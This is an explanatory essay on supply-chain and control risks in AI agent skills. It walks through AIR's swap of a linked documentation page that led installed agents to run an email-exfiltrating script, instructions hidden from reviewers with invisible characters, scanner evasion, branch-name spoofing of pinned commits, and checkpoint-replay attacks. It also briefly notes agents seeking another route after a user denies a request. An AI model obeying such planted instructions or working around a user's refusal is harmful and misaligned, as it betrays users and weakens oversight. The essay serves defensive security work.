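In June 2026, the security company AIR published an experiment with a skill whose files stayed the same throughout. AIR built the skill, called `brand-landingpage`, which offered to design a web page with Google's tool Stitch. It submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 GitHub stars, where it was accepted after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

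Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file and found no malicious line. Its instructions were to read an outside documentation page, treat it as "ground truth", and install whatever was missing without bothering the user with the details. Hoppe points out that an honest skill for a new tool could contain exactly the same instructions. The only thing wrong was the page's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

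At first, the address led to the real Stitch documentation. The scanners AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those built into the registry skills.sh, examined the submitted files and passed the skill. Once many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

| Time | Skill's digest | Linked page | What the agent does |
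|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Matches | Stitch documentation | Not yet installed |
| After installation | Matches | Stitch documentation | Sets up Stitch |
| After the swap | Matches | AIR's new instructions | Runs AIR's script |

A harness that checked the folder's digest before every use would have found a match each time. The digest covered the address in `SKILL.md`, and the address never changed. In September, Hoppe found that the file was still in the marketplace's repository.

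AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them by the email addresses it received, and The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed the number. AIR was also launching its own skill marketplace, which gave it a reason to make the problem look large. In a later post, *Plugin4Shell*, AIR wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents, although the script only sent one email address from each.

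The method works whatever the true number is. Scanners can recognise the risk in principle. In March 2026, skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) of a different Stitch skill had given a medium-level warning about a "runtime URL that controls agent". Such a warning may not stop many installations, because many useful skills refer to web pages.

A digest works much better when attackers change the skill itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign, discovered by Zenity Labs, in which attackers copied skills on skills.sh and later added code that stole credentials. AIR also reports that attackers hijacked 925 skills already in use by taking over the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. In both cases, an agent that checked the current files against an approved digest would have detected any change.

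### Three ways to deal with the linked page

The skill's author or the user could copy the Stitch documentation into the `reference` folder and change the instructions to use the copy. The folder's digest would then cover the documentation, and AIR's later swap would have had no effect. However, Stitch was new and changing quickly, so the copy would become out of date, and each new copy would change the digest and require re-approval. Whoever makes the copy also has to check it for further downloads, such as an instruction to install the latest version of a package.

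Another remedy is to leave the page where it is and record its digest in the skill, as a web page can do for a script with the `integrity` attribute. The folder's digest then covers the page too. The harness has to download the page and check its digest before the model sees any of it, because a model that has read an altered page may already be following it. This works well for a plain text file at a fixed address, but badly for a web page that includes today's date or a different advertisement on each visit, because the digest would change even if the instructions stayed the same.

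Denying network access would have stopped the agent from fetching the page, downloading the script and sending the email address. It would also have made the skill useless, because Stitch runs on Google's servers. A better rule would allow only Google's address for Stitch, so that a request to AIR's address fails. The operator has to look up Google's address independently, because a list built from the links in `SKILL.md` would have allowed AIR's site. The rule must also cover the agent's own web tools, because the agent opens the documentation itself rather than through a script in the skill.

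Copying is the obvious choice for `monthly-report`, because a page layout rarely changes and the skill needs no outside service. A short list of permitted hosts seems better for a skill like AIR's. The list also limits the damage from a skill whose own files are malicious, which neither a copy nor a hash of the page would do.

The harness has another chance to stop the attack when the agent asks to run the downloaded script. If the harness binds approval to the script, it has to ask the user, because the script is new. But the user, who has just asked for a landing page, sees only a request to install something for Stitch. Many people would approve it, particularly those in AIR's intended audience, who were not programmers.

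### What the reviewer doesn't see

A digest covers every byte of a skill, including any the reviewer never saw. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers 35,878 skills and reports that some malicious ones hide instructions from the people or programs that review them. The agent reads the whole text, including the instructions hidden from the reviewer.

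This can happen when a file contains characters that a screen does not display but some models read as text. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates this with an invisible instruction added to a real OpenAI skill. If a user approved that version, its digest would protect the hidden instruction against later changes. OpenClaw's shortened display of long commands caused a similar problem.

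Automated reviewers can miss malicious content that is plainly visible in a skill's files. Trail of Bits got malicious skills past the scanner on ClawHub (OpenClaw's registry), Cisco's scanner, and all three scanners used by skills.sh. Three of its four test skills took less than an hour to devise and build. Some scanners read only part of a long file or skipped file types they could not interpret, and a model used as a reviewer could accept a false explanation written into the skill.

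Reading all of a skill's files is a good start. In February, VirusTotal (2026) added a check that reads `SKILL.md` and any scripts or resources it refers to, then summarises what the skill does rather than what its author claims it does. Trail of Bits still got a skill past ClawHub's checks, which included this one. Trail of Bits also found that legitimate skills can look suspicious. For example, Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a script that loads extra code into another program to bypass a restriction in some sandboxes.

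A harness could fix the simpler part of the problem by refusing skills with invisible characters or unreadable files, and by showing the user the same text the model will receive. Banning all invisible characters would be too broad, because some languages and emoji need them. Whoever approves the skill would still have to read it.

### Skills that are harmless separately

Zhu and colleagues found that skills which pass review separately can cause harm when an agent uses them together. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) explains why reviewing each skill alone cannot rule this out. It treats a skill as a set of capabilities, in the loose sense of things the skill can do, and counts every order in which an agent could use some or all of them:

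$$\mathcal{G}(s)=\bigcup_{k=1}^{m}\mathcal{P}^{k}_{C(s)}$$

Here $C(s)$ is the set of the skill's $m$ capabilities, and $\mathcal{P}^{k}_{C(s)}$ is the set of ordered selections of $k$ of them. Suppose `monthly-report` can read sales figures and write a summary. An agent can do either action alone or both in either order, which gives four possibilities. A second skill that can look up customers and send email also has four. With both skills, an agent can select and order the four capabilities in 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 ways. Separate reviews cover only eight of these. One of the other 56 is to read the sales figures and then send an email.

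Most of the 56 are harmless, and the count leaves out the text or data that passes between the actions. But requiring the combination to be safe is stricter than requiring each skill to be safe, because two safe skills can be unsafe together.

A separate digest for each skill has the same limit, because both digests can match even when the agent sends the figures to a customer. A harness could hash the list of all installed skills and ask the user to approve the whole set, but then the user would have to reconsider every earlier approval whenever a skill was added. With 20 skills installed, few users could say what the twenty-first changes. Giving the agent only the tools that the current task needs would be easier. If the agent can't send email while it prepares the sales report, the second skill can't make it email the figures to a customer.

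### Workloft's lockfile

A *lockfile* records the exact version of each component that someone has accepted. Workloft, a team that runs a fleet of AI agents, made one for its skills after finding that scanning alone created a lot of work. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, November 2026) describes how the team ran NVIDIA's scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The scanner produced 276 high or critical findings. The team read them all and found that 269 were false alarms and none were malicious. The scanner did block nine of ten bad skills that the team planted.

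The lockfile shows only whether the files are still the ones the team accepted. In *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a Python script that computes one digest for each of 60 units on the team's main machine, including skills, plugins and a local MCP server with its Python packages. The script records the targets of symbolic links without following them. Each day at 04:00, it recomputes the digests in about six seconds and sends an alert listing every added, removed or modified file.

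The lockfile gave the correct result in all ten cases the team planted. In seven, the team made a suspicious change, such as adding one line to a skill's instructions, replacing a file with a link to a file of secrets, or editing a file without changing its size and faking its timestamp. The other three were a deleted skill, a harmless new skill and a folder with no changes. The test was small and run by the tool's developers, but it included several cases that a weaker check would get wrong. None of the cases involved a change to a linked web page, and the lockfile would not have detected AIR's swap.

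The daily check sends alerts but never blocks anything. If a skill changes at 05:00, agents can use the new version for 23 hours before the team hears about it, and can keep using it afterwards unless someone removes it. Checking the skill each time an agent loads it would close most of that gap. Hashing all 60 units takes six seconds, so hashing one should take a fraction of a second.

### Waiting before accepting an update

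For 14 days after a unit changes, Workloft's tool does not record the new digest as accepted unless someone overrides the wait and gives a written reason. The delay gives the team time to read the changes, and gives other users and security researchers time to discover a malicious release before the team accepts it.

In Workloft's version, the changed files are already on the machine during the 14-day wait, so agents can use them before the team has decided whether to trust them. To get the full benefit of the wait, a team would have to keep running the old version and store the new one where agents can't load it.

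That stricter arrangement also delays updates that fix security flaws. Suppose `monthly-report` has the flaw from the earlier example, in which a supplier's data can determine which file the script overwrites, and the author publishes a fix on 1 December. For a team that waits 14 days, waiting is more dangerous than updating, because the team will run the flawed version until 15 December and anyone who compares the two versions can work out how to exploit it.

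Workloft's override deals with this, provided someone reads the change before using it. An attacker can easily call a malicious release an urgent security fix. A genuine fix to one script is often only a few lines, so reading it may take minutes, and the written reason leaves a record of who decided and why. (A team that uses the override for every update has given up the wait.)

Attackers can also outlast the delay by adding code that does nothing for the first three weeks. The method depends partly on other people using the new version sooner. If everyone waited 14 days, only those who inspect releases without running them for real work would be likely to find the problem in time. AIR's swap would not have started the delay, because no file changed.

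### What registries and agents pin

Registries often identify a skill's version by its *commit hash*, which stands for one exact snapshot of a Git repository. The skills.sh *Security Audit* (2026) of a skill called `stitch` gives the full hash of the version that the security company Socket examined. The registry Tessl shows a shortened hash next to each skill's scan result. These hashes let users see which version passed, but protect them only if their agent installs that version.

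Marketplaces for plugins, which can bundle several skills, go further by pinning a plugin to a commit hash that the agent is supposed to install. In September 2026, AIR showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had all requested the pinned commit without checking what they received. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git allows a branch name to look like a commit hash, and may choose the branch when both exist. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. Although the commit hash was a digest, the agents used it only as a name for looking up code. The fix was to compare the downloaded commit's hash with the pinned one and stop if they differed.

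Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Check of the downloaded commit |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Added in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Added in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix found |
| Gemini CLI | None planned, as Google is retiring it for most users |

The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 omit the fix, so the evidence for that version is AIR's report that Anthropic confirmed it. Codex's public changelog includes the new check.

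Signatures would add information about who published a skill. Snyk found that ClawHub required no code signing and let anyone with a week-old GitHub account and a `SKILL.md` file publish. A signature would help if an attacker took over a repository but lacked the original author's signing key. It would not have exposed `brand-landingpage`, because AIR was the real author and could have signed the skill.

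## Agent libOS: tools that an agent writes for itself

AIR wrote its skill before anyone installed it, so reviewers had a file to read. Other agents write their own tools during a task. Live-SWE-agent starts with little more than a shell and builds the tools it needs while it fixes a bug. With Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 77.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The runtime in *Exo* (2026) lets agents revise every part of their harness as they work.

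Self-written tools are often unsafe even when nobody is attacking the agent. In the experiments of *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents running on leading models frequently created tools with security weaknesses and reused them in later tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the rate at over 76% of cases for agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are now old models. In its example, an agent writes a tool to upload and share harmless files and may later use it on private ones.

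Zhang (2026) designed Agent libOS, a research system from Tsinghua University, on the assumption that agents will keep gaining tools and that some of those tools will be bad. Its founding principle is that an agent may change what it can ask for, but doing so must not change what it is authorised to affect or where its information may go. The system is a Python program that runs on top of an ordinary operating system, and each agent inside it is a *process* with its own tools, memory, working directory and permissions.

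### From source code to a file write

Suppose the sales agent writes the monthly summary often enough to want a tool for it. It proposes this TypeScript code (names simplified):

```
export async function run(args, libos) {
  const text =
    `Total for ${args.month}: ${args.total}`;
  return await libos.syscall("write_file", {
    path: "summary.txt",
    content: text
  });
}
```

The agent also submits a description of the tool's inputs and some tests. The runtime then validates the proposal. It limits the size of the code and rejects imports outside a permitted list, dynamic imports (which choose what to load while the code is running), and common ways of running text as code. If the tests pass in a sandbox, the runtime can register the tool, but only for the process that proposed it.

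A check of the source text can miss things, so Agent libOS doesn't rely on it for security. The runtime starts the tool in Deno without permission to read or write files, use the network, see environment variables, start other programs or call native code. The tool can reach anything outside Deno only by calling `libos.syscall`, which sends an operation's name and arguments to the Python runtime. TACIT's compiler would reject a forbidden program before it ran, whereas Agent libOS lets the program run and refuses the forbidden operation.

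When `save_summary` tries to write `summary.txt`, the runtime resolves the path to a file and applies the same checks as if the model had tried to write the file directly. The agent therefore gains no rights by writing a tool. Outside services work similarly. The tool can supply only parameters and the ID of a service that the operator has registered, not a web address or a password.

`save_summary` still has more rights than it needs, because the runtime checks the rights of the whole process and the tool can use any of them. A version that took its file name from a supplier's data would be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Cloudflare's loader could avoid this by giving the script an object that can only write the summary. In Agent libOS, as in CapScope, capabilities are records that the runtime looks up, not references that the code holds.

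### The admission rule

For a process $p$ and a request $r$, the runtime should carry out the operation only if six conditions hold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{admit}(p,r) \iff{}& \text{live}(p) \wedge \text{capability}(p,r) \wedge \text{ceiling}(p,r)\\
&\wedge \text{policyOrHuman}(p,r) \wedge \text{budget}(p,r) \wedge \text{operation}(r)
\end{aligned}
$$

For the write to `summary.txt`, they mean:

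| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Live process | The agent's process has not ended |
| Capability | The process holds the right to write this file |
| Task ceiling | The limits set for the current task allow the write |
| Policy or human | A fixed rule allows the write, or the user approves it |
| Budget | The process and its parent processes have enough of their allowance left |
| Concrete operation | The runtime has a defined file-writing operation, which checks the real path |

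A capability records the resource, the permitted rights, who issued it, who holds it, and any expiry time or limit on uses. It can allow an action, deny it, or require the runtime to ask a person. A denial overrides any permission. A process can pass a capability to a helper, but the helper's version can't be broader than the original.

The *task ceiling* is a separate set of limits that the operator writes for one task. Suppose the sales agent has a long-standing capability to write anywhere in the project, but today the user only wants an answer to a question about March. The ceiling can forbid all writes during this task without changing that capability. Even a generous ceiling doesn't give the agent any capability it lacks.

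If the operator leaves the ceiling out, the capabilities granted at launch still limit what the model may request, but the operator can grant more later. The file format also makes mistakes possible. In the current version, an empty list of permitted outside effects denies them all, while a missing list restricts nothing. In the previous version, an empty list also restricted nothing.

### Why approval cannot replace a capability

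Suppose planted text leads the agent to request a change to the user's shell startup file, for which the process has no capability. If the user approves the change, the fourth condition holds but the second still fails, so the runtime refuses the write. The user's approval only determines whether an action the agent already has the right to perform may go ahead.

The user can grant the missing right in a separate step. The runtime then issues a single-use capability, records who issued it, and keeps it within any explicit task ceiling. The model can't use an ordinary prompt to request sweeping rights, such as writing anywhere on the disk or running any shell command. A careless user could still grant one harmful write that the ceiling allows. An operator who expects the agent to read untrusted text should therefore set a ceiling.

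Approval alone may be a weak control. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) simulated agents that flood an approver with requests. The attacks succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even against the researchers' own system, which displays the exact action and limits the number of requests. The approvers were also simulated, so the percentages do not measure how real people behave.

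### Permission to send one message

An agent may be allowed to read the sales figures and to use an outside service, but not to send the figures to that service. Agent libOS therefore applies a second set of checks when information leaves the runtime. It labels data with its sensitivity, owner and level of trust. A summary made from confidential figures inherits their label. The operator keeps a register of what each recipient may receive.

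Suppose the agent wants to send the March summary to an accounting service that isn't cleared for confidential data. If the operator's rules allow exceptions, the user can approve this one message with an *exact release*. It would contain something like this:

```
sender      the sales agent's process
recipient   accounting service, as now registered
arguments   the exact message
sources     March figures, version 7
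labels      confidential
task        the limits in force for this task
deadline    14:30
```

The runtime uses up the release when it sends the message. The figures remain confidential, so sending a second message requires another release, even if it goes to the same service.

The runtime checks the details again just before *dispatch*, Zhang's term for sending. The user may take ten minutes to answer, and meanwhile a colleague might correct the March figures or the operator might change the service's registration. Either change makes the release invalid, because the user approved a message based on different data or for a differently defined recipient. The runtime also compares a digest of an MCP tool's specification just before calling the tool, so nobody can swap the specification between the check and the call.

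A release affects only secrecy. The supplier's data may also have a low *integrity* label, which means the runtime should not trust it for important actions, and a release doesn't raise that label. A payment operation could therefore reject an account number from the supplier's file even if the user had agreed to share the file. The agent also can't remove a label by passing data to a helper, because messages between processes keep their labels.

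### The hash of a tool's source

Agent libOS stores a hash of each self-written tool's source code, but no approval that Zhang describes depends on that hash. The admission rule does not check it, the user's approvals do not refer to it, and exact releases do not bind it.

Suppose the user has chosen "always allow" for writes to `summary.txt`. The agent then registers a new version of `save_summary` that subtracts 10% from every total. The new source has a different hash, but the process, file and operation are the same. The admission rule doesn't require asking the user again, so the tool can write the false totals.

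The missing check matters less for an exact release, because the release binds the message itself. If the agent rewrites the tool after the user approves the message, and the new version produces different text, the runtime blocks it. The user still has to notice any error already in the message.

Digests do have two other roles in the system. The runtime includes a hash of the task's limits in the record of each approval. It also uses hashes to decide whether to trust its own extensions, which are Python modules that it loads at startup. Zhang relies on capabilities for code that the runtime can restrict, but these modules run inside the runtime with its full rights, so Zhang relies on hashes for them instead.

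An approval could cover both the action and the code that performs it. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a system called EffectMatch ties each one-use approval to the current data, plan, policy and adapter (the component that connects the agent to a service). A change to any of these invalidates the approval. Agent libOS could similarly tie approvals to the code of self-written tools, since it already has their hashes.

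### Restoring and copying a saved agent

Many agent frameworks can save an agent's state as a *checkpoint* and return to it after an error. The saved state may include permissions that someone has since used or revoked. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee whose agent gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. In the paper's tests, the second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

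Kodathala and colleagues found a related problem in five of the ten agent runtimes they audited. If someone rolled back the run, an action approved for one execution could execute twice.

In Agent libOS, revocations take precedence over whatever a checkpoint contains. When a process *forks* a saved agent, creating a separate copy, the copy's rights over existing resources can include no more than:

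$$C_{\text{saved}} \cap C_{\text{now}} \cap M$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the set of rights in the checkpoint, $C_{\text{now}}$ is the set the original agent holds now, and $M$ is the set the task ceiling allows, if there is one. Suppose the sales agent saves a checkpoint on Monday, when it has permission to write to `summary.txt`, and the user revokes that permission on Tuesday. A copy made from the checkpoint on Wednesday has Monday's memory and the `save_summary` tool, but the tool can't write the file. If the user also gave the original agent a new right on Tuesday, the copy doesn't get it, because Monday's checkpoint doesn't contain it.

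A checkpoint can also become an *image*, a template for starting new agents. The image keeps the self-written tools and the skills. It keeps the old permissions over outside resources only as a list of what the agent used to need. The operator can consult this list, but it grants no permissions.

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint does not undo its effects outside the runtime, such as changed files and sent messages. The runtime reports the outside effects since the checkpoint, and someone has to decide what to do about them.

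### When an action may or may not have happened

A crash can leave a runtime unable to tell whether an action took place. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank. In their example, an agent pays Bob $500 and then contacts a service that Bob controls. The service returns a broken reply that crashes the agent, and the framework restores it to a point before the payment. Banks detect repeated requests by their reference numbers, but the model generates a new one for the second attempt, so the bank pays Bob again. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

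Before contacting an outside service, Agent libOS saves a record of the action it is about to take and reserves any limited-use permission the action needs. It then sends the request and records the outcome. If it crashes between these two steps, it marks the outcome as *unknown*. When the runtime restarts, it can request a receipt from the service if the service's interface supports this. Otherwise, it leaves the outcome unknown and can flag the task for attention. It does not treat a missing reply as proof that nothing happened, and it does not automatically resend the request.

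This can cause delays. If the crash comes just before a payment reaches the bank, the payee gets nothing until someone investigates. A late payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate, so this seems a sensible default. Zhang tested crashes at six points in the process, and each time the runtime sent the request at most once. Zhang does not claim that every action will happen exactly once.

### Tests with scripted actions

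The main safety test has 33 tasks in which a script, not a model, chooses each action. The scripts activate skills, register and run self-written tools, create helpers, reuse checkpoints and change Git repositories, and some of them try to go beyond the agent's rights. For each task, Zhang checked whether the agent completed its work and whether anything forbidden happened. Three simpler systems ran the same tasks, as did three versions of Agent libOS with one part removed:

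| System | Tasks completed | Safe tasks | Unauthorised effects | Permitted effects refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent libOS | 33 | 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Direct tool calls | 30 | 13 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Tool calls with confirmation | 31 | 13 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Blocking by type of tool | 24 | 13 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS without operation approval | 32 | 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
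| Agent libOS without separate memory areas | 33 | 31 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Agent libOS without limits on forked rights | 33 | 32 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

Zhang calculated the unauthorised rate only from actions that took place, and the refusal rate only from actions that the task allowed. Since nothing forbidden took place, the two results of 0 out of 119 describe the same permitted actions. Neither rate counts the attacks that the runtime blocked, so the 33 safe tasks are better evidence of protection than the 119 actions.

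Removing the limits on forked rights let one forbidden effect through, which supports the rule for copying saved agents. Removing operation approval let none through, so these tasks provide no evidence that the approval step made the agent safer, although it may matter in situations they don't cover.

The simpler systems are also weak comparisons, because Zhang built them to show what happens without certain controls, and the one that blocks tools by type is not a real operating-system sandbox. An earlier evaluation with 27 tasks had a false-denial rate of 7.0% because three self-modification attempts needed additional setup permissions. Zhang developed the system and its tests together, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the runtime follows its own rules in the cases Zhang thought of, and an outside attacker would probably try others.

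One Git check is a known exception to the admission rule. For some Git operations, trusted code inspects the repository for security purposes before the runtime has established the agent's authority or recorded the intended operation. The check is read-only and returns digests and a limited description of the data involved. If the runtime then admits the operation, it repeats the inspection under the normal rule. The code that performs the first check has to be correct without the usual protection, although the exception looks minor.

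### Runs with a real model

Zhang also ran Agent libOS 42 times with a real model, using the same model and provider throughout. Twelve of these runs tested complete workflows, with three runs of each:

- In the repository workflow, the agent edited files, ran a test command, and continued with a follow-up request after the runtime restarted.
- In the browser workflow, it issued one partial refund in a simulated customer portal that contained a planted instruction.
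- In the research workflow, it reconciled conflicting documents, which also contained a planted instruction.
- In the data-analysis workflow, it wrote a script and a data file and made a decision about releasing a product change.

All 12 runs were safe and met the requirements of their tasks.

The other 30 runs compared two ways of showing tools to the model, in 15 pairs. In one run of each pair, the model started with a short list of tools and could load skills to see more. In the other, it saw almost all the tool descriptions at once. The agent's rights were the same in both. All 30 runs achieved the intended result, but only 13 of the 15 in each group also used the expected method and finished properly. Starting with a short list reduced the average number of prompt tokens per run from about 104,000 to 71,000, but increased the average number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6.

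None of the tasks, as Zhang describes them, required the model to write a tool and then use it. The model wrote a script in the data-analysis workflow, but the evaluator never ran it. The results for self-written tools therefore come from the scripted tests. They do not measure how often a real model would write a useful tool that the runtime blocked, or a harmful one that stayed within its permissions.

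### What the runtime cannot control

Planted text can still mislead the model into misusing its rights. Once the accounting service has received the summary, Agent libOS can't stop the service from forwarding it.

Zhang also states that the system is not a kernel-grade sandbox. Local MCP servers and permitted shell commands can act outside its checks, so `python3 report.py` is as hard to control under Agent libOS as under CapScope. The same code written as a TypeScript tool would have to go through the runtime, so an operator gets much better protection by letting the agent register tools and denying it shell access.

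The trusted computing base includes the Python interpreter, the operating system, the database that stores permissions, and the person who answers approval requests. Anyone with direct access to the database can alter its records, so the operator must prevent the agent's shell commands and local MCP servers from accessing the database. For programs that need stronger isolation, Zhang recommends containers, small virtual machines or a separate remote service.

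## How the cases handle changed code, and what re-approval costs

Agent libOS lets an agent rewrite its own tool without approval, while OpenClaw will not run an approved script if even one character has changed. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | Fixed in advance | Time of check | Effect of changed code | Who decides | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Capabilities a snippet may use | Before each snippet runs | The compiler checks the new version | Library reviewer and operator | Programs the snippet starts; wrong answers |
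| Dynamic Workers, Hardened JavaScript | Objects the script receives | While the script runs | None; it runs with the same objects | Programmer of the loader or host | What the script does with data it may read |
| CapScope, PORTICO, AGENTCAP | Permitted tool calls | Before each call | None | Policy or contract author; in CapScope, a model proposes | What an allowed program does once running |
| Project files | Server definition (Cursor), hook definition (Codex), server name (Claude Code) | When the agent loads them | New prompt in Cursor and Codex, none in Claude Code | User | Scripts that the definition names |
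| OpenClaw | Arguments, folder, environment, one script | Just before the run | Refusal | User | Imported modules |
| Linux, browsers | Digest or signature of each file or script | As code loads | The kernel or browser blocks it | Administrator or website owner | Scripts in interpreters that skip the check; scripts loaded under `strict-dynamic` |
| Skills (Workloft's lockfile) | Every file in the skill | Once a day | An alert, but the skill still runs | The team | Linked web pages |
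| Agent libOS | Rights of the agent's process | At each operation | None | Operator and user | Shell commands, local MCP servers, false results |

The cases differ mainly in whether they limit what the code can reach or require the code itself to stay the same. TACIT, Dynamic Workers, the three task-permission systems and Agent libOS set limits and then let the agent change the code any number of times. Cursor, Codex's hooks, OpenClaw and the Linux and browser checks stop the code after any change they cover, even a harmless one.

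A limit on what code can reach also works when nobody has read the code, whereas a digest requires someone to judge the first version. Capabilities also differ from digests in needing most of the human work at the start, when someone sets the limits, and a mistake there applies to every later version of the code. AGENTCAP includes a program that checks a policy before use. It lists which permissions an agent could hold together, flags dangerous pairs, such as access to sensitive data and a way to send messages outside, and reports legitimate tasks that the policy would make impossible. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the program can't correct a policy author who trusted the wrong source.

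With digests, the work continues for as long as the code keeps changing.

### The cost of wider coverage

In several of the cases, the digest did not cover code that mattered, such as `totals.py` or the script that a hook runs. Covering more files would fix that, but approvals would then lapse more often.

Suppose each file in a project has a 2% chance of changing in any week, independently of the others. These figures are invented. A digest over $n$ files stays valid for the week only if none of them changes, so the chance that it lapses is:

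$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

| Files covered | Weeks in which the approval lapses |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

The user has to approve a change about once a year with one file, and in about 51 weeks out of 52 with 200 files.

One commit often touches many files, so real changes are not independent. If the 200 files changed only in ten fixed groups of 20, and each group had a 2% chance of changing each week, the approval would lapse in 18% of weeks. The user would then have at least 20 changed files to read. Both versions of the example average four changed files per week, so grouping reduces the number of prompts but not the total amount of reading.

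2% a week is far too low for a folder where an agent is working, because the agent may change the same file several times in an hour.

### Ways to ask less often

The harness can show the user only what has changed since the last approval, as Mindgard proposes. The approval still lapses in 98% of weeks, but each review is shorter. But the reviewer no longer sees the surrounding code. Suppose one update adds a function called `save_copy`, which sends a file to an outside server, and nothing uses it yet. A month later, another update adds the line `save_copy(config)`, which looks harmless to a reviewer who has forgotten what the function does.

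The user can also approve a publisher's key. The harness then runs any file with a valid signature from that publisher, including new versions. If 180 of the 200 files come from approved publishers, the digest approval has to cover only the other 20, and that approval lapses in 33% of weeks. However, the user no longer controls which version runs, so a dishonest publisher, or anyone who steals the signing key, can supply new code without triggering an approval prompt. A delay like Workloft's 14-day wait would reduce that risk.

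The digest could instead cover only the settings files that can start programs. With five such files, the approval would lapse in 10% of weeks at the invented rate. It would lapse less often in practice if Mindgard is right that teams seldom edit these files.

It is hard to say which files belong in this group. Docker's *Workspace trust* lists files that an agent in a sandbox can change, including Git hooks, automated job definitions, editor tasks, and build files such as `Makefile` and `package.json`. A `package.json` file mixes commands with details such as the project's version number, so it could be placed inside or outside the group. Ordinary code outside the group can still change without review, which was one argument for trusting whole folders.

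The harness can also let code change freely and ask the user only when the code needs new capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default sandbox lets commands write only in the project folder and blocks the network. Codex asks the user before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. CapScope's design lets the user approve one extra permission when a task turns out to need it, although Bouras and colleagues turned this off in their tests.

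OpenAI has published figures that suggest how many prompts this avoids. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Needed review, and Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Needed review, and Auto-review denied | 7 |

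Auto-review automatically approves or denies actions in place of the user. After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox's settings.

Of the four methods, this one suits code that an agent keeps rewriting, because a new draft needs no decision unless it needs more access. The user no longer reviews anything inside the limits, so a script that starts producing false totals causes no prompt. An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. That may be useful,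 but it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action itself, not just the permission.

### What approval rates show

A prompt protects the user only if the user considers it before answering. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that the figure had risen to 97%.

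A high approval rate alone does not show that people review carelessly, because the rate also depends on what the agent asks to do. If the seven actions Auto-review denied were the only harmful ones among the 720, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.0% of the requests, and so would a reviewer who rejected seven at random. One who approved everything without reading would reach 100%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users paid less attention, or that newer models made fewer bad requests.

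Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may be supervising the work without relying on approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, so it doesn't prove that trust is growing.

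A better test of care is to include a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

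This is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97% figure, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Low stakes don't explain why the rate fell during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. However, people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of tiredness.

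There are similar signs in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by coding agents, with each person reviewing at least ten changes. As reviewers gained experience, they approved changes more often and scrutinised them less. They were reviewing finished code rather than permission prompts, and some of the extra approvals could be due to improvements in the agents.

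Some prompts also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, such as a bare request to run `python3 setup.py`. (Some reports had both problems.)

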